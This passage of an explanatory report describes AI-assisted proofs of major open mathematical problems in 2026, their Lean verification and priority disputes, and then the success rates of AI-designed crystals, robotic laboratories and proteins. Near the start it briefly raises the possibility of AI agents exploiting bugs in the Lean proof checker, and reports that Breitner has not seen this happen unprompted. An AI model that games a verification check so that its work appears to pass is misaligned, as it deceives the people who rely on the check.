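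Lean has since added a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as most of mathematics does. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

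Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and volunteers certified it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the volunteers confirmed the statement, compiled the code, compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and ran several checkers. Confirming the statement was easy because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib.

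Understanding the proof takes longer. *Mathematicians Around the World Continue to Tackle the Riemann Hypothesis with AI* (Wang, 2026) reports that it came as 17 million lines of code and that Buzzard said it contained long, useless detours in places. Volunteers began using AI to shorten the code so that people could eventually read the argument. Anthropic's team then cut it by more than 98% within a week of its release. A shorter proof is easier to study, but someone still has to identify the ideas that make it work.

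### From the Olympiad to FrontierMath

In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry system scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, in July 2025, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, just enough for gold. They solved five of the six problems in ordinary prose within the students' time limit. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI asked former medallists to mark its own. Systems that used Lean also did well. The American company Harmonic reached gold standard with Aristotle, and Seed-Prover 1.5 later solved five problems, though one took it 16.5 hours.

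Developers now need harder math tests. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of difficult problems with known answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September 2026.

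Epoch had revised the problems in June 2026, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. A score of 98% would mean solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which is a reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. But GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on the others (25%), although the difference was not statistically significant. A model that scores near 100% must also have solved most of the problems its maker had not seen.

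The result mostly shows that Tier 4 is now too easy to tell the best models apart. Tier 4 doesn't test whether a model can solve a problem that nobody has solved, and Epoch has a separate collection of open problems for that.

### What each country's groups publish

American companies tend to publish results more readily than methods. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, but neither it nor Anthropic has published a full account of how it trained its strongest models. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, told Science that the lack of transparency about the Riemann hypothesis proof was unsettling. She added that anyone can check or simplify the proof because it is written in Lean.

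Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American owner, has published more about its methods, though sometimes late. It announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and explained the method in *Nature* in November 2025. It released a detailed paper on AlphaEvolve immediately, but Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* noted that outside researchers could not use the system at the time. Other developers used the description to build an open-source imitation called OpenEvolve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns.

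Chinese companies have been more open about provers. DeepSeek lets anyone download DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and DeepSeekMath-V2. ByteDance described the rewards, choice of training problems and computing budget for Seed-Prover, but does not appear to have released the trained model.

British academics have recently contributed more to checking than to building provers. Buzzard works in London, and Paulson and Hansen are at Cambridge. Their criticisms are useful to all three countries because they all use Lean, which is open source. A company can publish a Lean proof for its rivals to confirm without revealing how it finds proofs.

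## Which open mathematical problems has AI solved, and who did it?

Between May and December 2026, AI models from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two of these, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, are Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The table lists the largest results.

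| Problem | Date (2026) | Organisation | Answer | How it was checked | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance: how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart? | May | OpenAI (US) | More than Erdős conjectured | Nine outside mathematicians | Posed the question |
| Jacobian: if polynomial formulas can be reversed near every point, can other polynomials always reverse them everywhere? | July | Anthropic (US) | No, in three or more dimensions | Direct calculation | Explained the counterexample afterwards |
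| Navier–Stokes: can a smoothly flowing fluid reach infinite speed in a finite time? | September | OpenAI (US) | Yes, if a smooth force pushes it | Lean | Developed the underlying method; passed findings between groups of agents |
| Fourier transform and integer multiplication: how few steps do they take? | October, November | OpenAI (US) | Fewer than experts believed | Lean, for the November result on the Fourier transform | Set the task |
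| Local smoothing: how sharply can waves focus? | October | OpenAI (US) | As the 1991 conjecture predicted | Lean | Set the task |
| Riemann hypothesis: do all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line? | November | Anthropic (US) | Yes | Lean and several independent checkers | Chose the approach and guided the early work |
| VP versus VNP: can short chains of additions and multiplications compute every formula in a certain large class? | November | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately (US) | No | Lean | Set the task |
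| Invariant subspace: does every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space map some smaller closed part of it into itself? | December | Anthropic (US) | No | Anthropic's researchers and computer proof checkers | Confirmed the argument |

People could check the first two results without Lean. Nine outside mathematicians verified the unit distance proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The Jacobian counterexample is a set of formulas that a computer can test almost instantly. But Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that trying formulas one after another would probably never have found it.

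The proof of local smoothing also settled other problems. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around, and human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

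The invariant subspace problem is easy to answer in three dimensions, because every linear transformation there maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, the setting of quantum mechanics. Claude built a transformation for which it doesn't hold. Claude's paper is five pages long, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

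### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have extended it to values of *s* where this sum is infinite. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some trivial cases, ζ(*s*) is zero only when the real part of *s* is 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes below any given size stays close to a known estimate. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this the best possible control over the count. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate misses by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error can't be more than 1.1 million.

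Anthropic had already reported in August 2026 that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a better limit on where the zeros can lie.

The successful attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis began with a mathematical tool that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced on 6 October. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the work from that tool to the finished proof on 16 November. The tool builds on the work of Sergei Stepanov, who found a simple proof of a similar hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

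Stepanov showed that an equation has few solutions by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most ten solutions.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards a similar but realistic case. Claude then proposed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each doing the job of one repeat. For primes up to *X*, it suggested using about √*X* lifts, or 1,000 for primes up to a million.

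Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he is still learning some of the mathematics it used. So he chose the direction, and Claude did most of the technical work. The failure in August suggests that his guidance mattered, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic's models were also improving quickly.

Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track. He released only the 17 million lines of Lean, which volunteers certified a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an exported copy with no executable code, so nothing malicious in the original could interfere.

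That certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that can track, for example, how many primes end in 7. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, checked both results. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas.

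Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof and posted the result on 25 November. Rubinstein describes two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, which is why accounts of its length differ. The compact edition passed six checkers, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT has checked both.

With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide to the argument, but it is still a draft. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further statements but does not fully prove any of them. Readers still have to get the missing steps from the Lean code.

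Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a possible second proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Readers using AI models found problems in it the same day, and Masullo says it is far from ready.

The solution came sooner than expected. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of this problem.

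### A Fourier transform with fewer steps

A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. It takes *n* measurements, such as the air pressure at *n* moments during a sound, and calculates the strength of *n* frequencies:

*X*ₖ = Σ *x*ⱼ · *e*^(−2π*ijk*/*n*), adding over *j* from 0 to *n* − 1

Here *x*ⱼ is a measurement, *X*ₖ is the strength of a frequency and *i* is the square root of −1. Calculating each strength separately takes about *n* steps, so calculating all *n* of them takes about *n*² steps.

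The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits a list of *n* numbers into two halves, transforms each half in the same way and combines the results. A list of 2²⁰ numbers, about a million, is reduced to single numbers after 20 rounds of halving. Each round takes about *n* steps, so the total is about *n* log *n*, where the logarithm is the number of halvings.

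OpenAI's models beat this in two stages. On 6 October they produced an algorithm that takes very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 24 November OpenAI proved that about *n* times the square root of log *n* steps are enough and that no method can do with fewer, according to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026). For *n* = 2²⁰, leaving constants aside, the three methods compare like this:

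| Method | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each frequency separately | *n*² | 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform | *n* log *n* = *n* × 20 | 21 million |
| New method | *n* √(log *n*) ≈ *n* × 4.47 | 4.7 million |

The new method needs about 4.5 times fewer steps for a list of this size, but the old one is still faster if constant factors make each step of the new method more than 4.5 times as much work. The advantage grows very slowly, reaching only about 6.3 times for a list of a trillion numbers. The proof applies to the standard linear-circuit model, in which each step combines numbers by adding them and multiplying by constants. A real computer also spends time moving data, so the result does not mean that a phone would run four times faster.

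The October work also included a way to multiply very long whole numbers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. David Harvey, who helped find the first method that reached *n* log *n*, noted that most experts believed nobody could do better. The November proof settles the question for the Fourier transform but not for multiplication.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

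∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

The left side is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side gives the effects of pressure *p*, viscosity (the fluid's internal friction, with strength *ν*) and any outside force *f*. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The Millennium problem asks whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly must always stay smooth, or whether its speed *u* can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup.

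The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Proving A or B means showing that the flow stays smooth forever when no outside force acts. Proving C or D means showing that a blowup can happen, and the person proving it may choose a smooth outside force. In each pair, the fluid fills infinite space in one version and a repeating box in the other.

OpenAI proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force into a vortex. The vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin shape. It shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite. The hard part was making the huge terms in the equation nearly cancel, because otherwise the force would have to become infinite too.

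The proof therefore settles the official problem, but it does not show that a fluid can blow up when nothing pushes it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced that stronger result, which they obtained with heavy use of AI, on 20 November. Tao (2026), *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists that day's results from best understood to least, starting with Alpöge and Buckmaster's work with Matei Coiculescu on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The Euler proof has both a readable paper and a Lean version.

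None of this has immediate practical consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that real fluids consist of molecules, while the equations treat them as perfectly smooth.

OpenAI reached its proof mainly by running a very strong model on a very large scale. It gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and nearly 100 of them solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful findings between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, 88 hours after the first agents had started. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, which few universities could afford even if they had the model.

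### Who deserves the credit?

Both teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Their method adds an endless series of small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. Tao (2026) explains that the slower parts of the flow amplify each new correction until it dominates, just in time for the next one. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used the method to produce a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was too rough for the Millennium problem. The AI-assisted teams found ways to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two Madrid mathematicians are the heroes of the story.

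The dispute between the two teams is more bitter. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force by 22 August. They wanted more time to make it readable, but published it just before midnight on 7 September, after news of their work reached OpenAI. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster had used OpenAI's Codex for the project, and he asked whether his private sessions had helped produce the company's proof. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, he also said that OpenAI had proposed he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, and that Bubeck had called it annoying that Alpöge works at Anthropic. Scientific American reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations.

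OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved Millennium problems. It acknowledges that Alpöge and Buckmaster were first to solve the Euler problem with a force, and says it offered to publish at the same time as them. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication, but it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

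That exception matters because a model can learn from a conversation during training without anyone looking it up. There is also good evidence against simple copying. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without a force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet done. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were also public, so the agents could have found the general approach in a stored copy of the internet. Only OpenAI could investigate what the agents learned from the training data.

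Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, made a similar complaint. In August, OpenAI announced that its model had solved an open question in group theory, and Thom and Gábor Kun believe the model absorbed their ChatGPT discussions about it. Neither complaint has been proven, and two cases are weak evidence for the pattern Torres sees, but they give mathematicians with unpublished ideas a reason to check their privacy settings. The mathematician Olga Holtz pointed out that Lean can't settle these disputes, because a formal proof shows that a result is correct, not who discovered it.

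### OpenAI's October release

In early October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". Williams counts 706 significant results, while Torres quotes Quanta's count of 377. Williams and Quanta probably differ in what they treat as a separate result. Most of the 377 came from a single prompt, so people contributed much less to them than Alpöge did to the Riemann hypothesis.

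One of the most important is the generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeros of *L*-functions all lie at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1, though not necessarily on the line where it is 1/2. This immediately rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, which would lie very close to 1 and disrupt the expected pattern of the primes. OpenAI also released a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist.

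Number theorists had spent decades on Landau–Siegel zeros. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that this proof was in some ways more emotional for him than the larger one, "because it's what I really tried to do." If the zeros had existed, mathematicians could have used them to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

Mathematicians soon began competing to simplify the proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found an elegant version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model, and he claims no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages. He says it became shorter because he was aiming for more elementary methods.

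Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, generally doesn't read AI-written papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks it questions when he gets stuck. This may be a good way to learn from such papers, since an AI can't give a seminar to explain its work.

### How Chinese and British results compare

American companies built the models behind all the results in the table. British mathematicians have done more to explain and simplify such results than to produce them. Google DeepMind is the main exception, if one counts it as British, but its answers to Erdős problems are much smaller than the results in the table.

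China has strong theorem provers but no publicly known result on this scale. In October 2026 a Chinese model reportedly settled a problem that had been open for more than 30 years, but a problem's age is a poor measure of its difficulty. Some of Erdős's questions stayed open for decades because hardly anyone tried them, whereas generations of leading mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Better measures are how many experts had tried a problem and how much else follows from the answer. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and local smoothing rank very high on both.

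### What the Fields medallists object to

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration about AI companies. According to Torres, they argued that the companies' focus on benchmarks is "severely misaligned" with the goals of mathematics. A company can count a solved problem as a success as soon as a computer accepts the proof, but mathematicians also want to know why the result is true, because the reasons often help with other problems.

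The Riemann proof supports their complaint, since Lean certified it before anyone could explain it. Emily Riehl also objects that Anthropic has been too secretive about how it found the proof. This secrecy matters because knowing which approaches failed can be as useful as seeing the one that worked. The Landau–Siegel proof is evidence against the complaint. OpenAI's version appeared in early October, and within weeks mathematicians, helped by the same kind of model that produced it, had turned it into something a specialist can read in an afternoon.

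OpenAI has at least adopted some of the critics' language. It presented its local smoothing proof under a title about working with academic communities and building scientific understanding. It also said in September it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for Navier–Stokes.

The Clay Mathematics Institute is in no hurry to award a Millennium Prize. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the Navier-Stokes problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation process as deliberately slow. On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) said the Riemann announcement had "enormous historic significance". The institute admits that it wrote its rules before formal checking was so advanced, but it still wants both a correct proof and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding it. Requiring both seems right for a prize meant to encourage new ideas.

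A group of 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard suggested that departments might stop asking job and promotion candidates to describe their future research, because research methods are changing too quickly.

### P versus NP is still open

P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Filling in a giant sudoku seems much harder than checking a completed one, but nobody has proved that a fast way to fill it in is impossible. Most experts believe the answer is no.

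In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic relative of this conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *Two AI Companies Publish Proofs of "VP ≠ VNP" on the Same Day*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at important steps. Both proofs have formal versions.

The standard example compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, both formulas multiply one number from each row and column in every possible way. The permanent adds up all the products, while the determinant adds some and subtracts others.

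The minus signs make the determinant much easier to calculate. They let a computer subtract a multiple of one row from another without changing the answer, and repeat this until only one product is left. A 20×20 table takes a few thousand steps. The same subtraction changes the permanent, and the best known methods for calculating the permanent take about twice as much work for each extra row. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no short chain of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, and the new proofs show that he was right.

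This does not settle P versus NP. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that an algebraic method may only add and multiply, and must give the right formula for any numbers. An ordinary computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, so it might use shortcuts that algebra doesn't allow. Zhang quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who calls the new techniques powerful but says researchers still have to find out where they apply, and Varun Kanade of Oxford, who says P versus NP will need new mathematics.

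Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026) confirmed on 3 December that P versus NP was still open. Aaronson wrote in late November that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". But Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, sees no good approach and stands by his prediction that neither people nor machines will find a proof in his lifetime.

On prediction markets, the chance that somebody will resolve the question before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a week. Mowshowitz calls that an overreaction. He is probably right, because a proof about additions and multiplications is only indirect evidence about a problem that allows far more kinds of shortcut. But the forecasters who doubted that AI would solve another Millennium problem in 2026 also had good reasons.

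## How many AI-designed compounds, materials and medicines have worked?

Laboratories have made only a tiny share of the crystals that AI has predicted, and by August 2026 no AI-designed medicine had reached the market. AI-designed proteins have done better. In two large 2026 tests, about 11% and 27% of the new designs attached to their targets.

A computer can check a formal proof in hours, but a compound has to get through several stages in the physical world. Suppose a company wants a solid that lets lithium ions pass through it, to replace the flammable liquid in a battery:

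1. A model proposes thousands of crystals.
2. Software calculates which of them are likely to be stable and to conduct ions, and discards the rest.
3. A laboratory tries to make the most promising ones.
4. Instruments measure whether the product has the predicted structure and how well it conducts.
5. Researchers, or an AI, use the results to choose the next candidates and repeat the cycle.
6. A factory works out how to make tonnes of the material at a reasonable price.

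People say a candidate "worked" at very different points in this process. Most published success rates come from steps 3 and 4, so they show that a substance exists or that a protein sticks to something, but not that anyone can use it.

### How to predict whether a crystal is stable

A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other substances. To test this on a computer, chemists calculate the energy of the proposed crystal and compare it with the energy of the lowest-energy mixture of other compounds that contains the same atoms.

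Take two imaginary elements, A and B, which already form two known compounds. A₃B has an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom compared with the pure elements, and AB₃ has −0.60. Lower is better. A model now proposes a new compound, AB. One unit of A₃B and one of AB₃ together contain four atoms of each element, the same proportions as AB, so the energy to beat is:

(−0.40 − 0.60) / 2 = −0.50 eV per atom

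If AB has an energy of −0.53 eV, it is 0.03 eV, or 30 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), below the mixture and should be stable. If its energy is −0.46 eV, it is 40 meV above the mixture and will tend to separate into A₃B and AB₃, even though its energy is lower than that of the pure elements.

On a graph of energy against composition, straight lines between the stable compounds form a boundary called the convex hull, and all other compounds lie above it. If a new compound falls below the hull, the hull is redrawn to include it.

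The test is a sensible filter, but it wrongly rejects some materials and wrongly accepts others. Diamond is slightly above the hull because graphite has a lower energy, yet diamonds last. Other crystals pass but nobody can make them, for example because the ingredients form something else first and stay in that form. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* that the usual calculations describe materials at absolute zero and often favour structures that laboratories can't make.

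### What happened to the 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME model had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which it called 380,000 stable. Google DeepMind (2023) also reported that laboratories around the world had already made 736 of them:

736 / 380,000 = 0.19%, or about one in 516

Experiments have confirmed 0.03% of all 2.2 million structures predicted by GNoME. In August 2026, Xinhua still put the confirmed share at under 0.2%, citing GNoME as an example of the verification bottleneck that worries Chinese scientists.

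This is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the crystals. The laboratories that made the 736 worked independently of DeepMind. Their results are good evidence that GNoME can recognise real materials, but they don't show that it led anyone to a new one. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) repeats a warning from DeepMind's team that each predicted crystal can take months of experiments to make.

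More recent figures are not much more encouraging. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME's predictions with a database of known crystal structures and found 17 predicted materials that someone had recently made. The true number is probably higher, since a material can take years to appear in a database after it is made.

The number of crystals counted as stable also depends on the method of calculation. The Materials Project, an open database of calculated materials, has been adding GNoME's predictions. In the forum thread *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, a user asked why it listed only 45,608 of them. A reply said the project planned to release about 119,000, or 31% of DeepMind's list, that it had initially found stable with a different method. The others may still be stable, but a chemist choosing what to make would sensibly start with crystals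 that are stable by both methods.

Physicists at the University of Florida tested such predictions by trying to make 34 of the compounds, each containing three elements (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*). Most did not form in the predicted structure and came out as mixtures of several substances or as disordered versions of the target. The team used only arc melting, so another method might have worked for some of those that failed.

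Disorder is a common reason for failure. The calculation gives every atom a fixed place, but in a real crystal two similar metals may swap places at random. GNoME's predictions may be especially prone to this because they often contain several metals, which creates more opportunities for swaps. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* used its own model to pick out the GNoME structures that seemed possible to make. Among those with four elements, 81% contained three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element structures that chemists have made.

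Choosing candidates that should be easy to make may raise the success rate. Prein and colleagues, at the French company Altrove and the Technical University of Munich, scored unmade structures from GNoME and two other databases by how easy they would be to make, then made 7 of 16 targets in three days. Their 44% success rate is higher than the Florida result, but the comparison is rough because the two teams chose different compounds and used different methods.

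### The dispute over A-Lab

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published on the day DeepMind announced GNoME, reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

The team picked targets that calculations predicted to be thermodynamically stable or very nearly so. Models trained on published papers suggested up to five recipes for each target, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products. If the target made up less than half of a product, another program used the results of earlier reactions to choose a new recipe.

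Other researchers soon questioned whether A-Lab had identified its products correctly and whether they were new. A-Lab used x-ray diffraction, which records the pattern a crystal makes when it scatters x-rays. Related compounds can have nearly identical patterns, particularly in a powder that contains several substances. A new ordered compound may therefore be hard to tell from a known disordered one.

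In a later *Author Correction*, the team explained that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". It also re-examined the measurements by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The team confirmed 36 compounds, called four inconclusive and removed one that it had mistakenly included in the training data. The corrected result is 36 of 57, or 63%.

The critics were therefore right about the claim that made the headlines, but the work was still a useful demonstration that robots can make powders they have not made before. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 successes, and the program that learned from failed reactions found working recipes for the other six. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked.

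The experiment had no control group of human chemists, so it can't show whether A-Lab did better than people would have. In two cases people clearly did better, by regrinding failed samples and heating them to a higher temperature, which produced the target. These are standard procedures, but A-Lab's program couldn't choose them.

Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relationship between a target's calculated stability and whether A-Lab could make it. The calculations also put one oxide of lanthanum and manganese 120 meV per atom above the hull, although chemists make it regularly. Targets only had to be within 10 meV of the hull, so an error in the calculated energy of a competing compound can be many times larger than the margin that decides whether a candidate passes the stability test.

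### Self-driving laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Newer laboratories give language models more of the work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the American company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to reduce the cost of making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 analysed the data, formed hypotheses and designed the experiments, and Ginkgo's machines ran all 36,000 of them (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*). According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the cost fell by 40%.

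This saving is a practical result, and better than a predicted one because the laboratory measured it. But GPT-5 improved a known process and did not discover a new compound. It is also unclear how much GPT-5 contributed, since an older optimisation program might also have found a cheaper recipe if it had run 36,000 experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations "significant".

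Another laboratory looked for solids that conduct lithium ions, which safer batteries would need. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents help run the search, and reports that the search covered compounds containing 19 different metals. These materials react with air, whereas A-Lab could only attempt compounds that are stable in air. So robots can now handle a wider range of compounds, but a battery maker would still need to know how long these materials last and what they cost.

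Self-driving laboratories also work on softer materials. *Materials Informatics* (2026) lists Polybot, at Argonne National Laboratory, which makes polymers.

King points out that when a language model runs a laboratory, a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce materials or hurt someone.

Measured results from China are harder to find. Goodrich mentions DeepChem, a Chinese company whose automated laboratories can run experiments around the clock, and SteelBERT, a model from a Beijing research centre that predicts the strength of steel from a description of how it is made. He also says Xiaomi has "reportedly" used AI to design light alloys for electric cars. He gives no measurements for any of these. Chinese companies may have good results that they prefer to keep from competitors.

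Britain is in a similar position. The best-known British result is still the catalyst that Liverpool's mobile robot found, which predates the current generation of AI models. Google DeepMind's planned superconductor laboratory would be a much larger test.

### Proteins that stick to their targets

Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking it or changing what it does. A protein designed to attach to a chosen target is called a binder. Designing one means choosing its three-dimensional shape, finding a sequence of amino acids that folds into that shape, and predicting whether the protein will fit the target.

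On 24 November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 could design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary computer code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes evidence of binding to five targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, identifies the targets as human proteins, including PD-L1, which some cancer medicines block.

Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's protein designs and helped to choose which ones to test, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Independently Design Protein Structures* (2026). The protein company Onava then tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

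The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%. OpenAI's result looks worse, but the two percentages come from separate experiments, so they can't show which model is better. OpenAI also says that its newest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8% on a computer benchmark, where GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. No laboratory has yet tested the newest model's advantage.

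In a second experiment, the models rewrote parts of antibodies that already worked. Of 182 new versions of six nanobodies, which are very small antibodies, 128 bound (70%), and 179 of 272 altered fragments of five antibodies used as medicines also bound (66%). These higher rates are unsurprising because keeping an antibody working is much easier than designing one from nothing.

Anthropic had taken a different approach in August, using its models to run the specialised tools rather than replace them. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two versions of Claude received about 16,000 words of general instructions, the names of the targets and a computing budget. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should bind, installed and ran open-source design programs, and ranked its 30 best designs. No one changed these designs before testing.

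| | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
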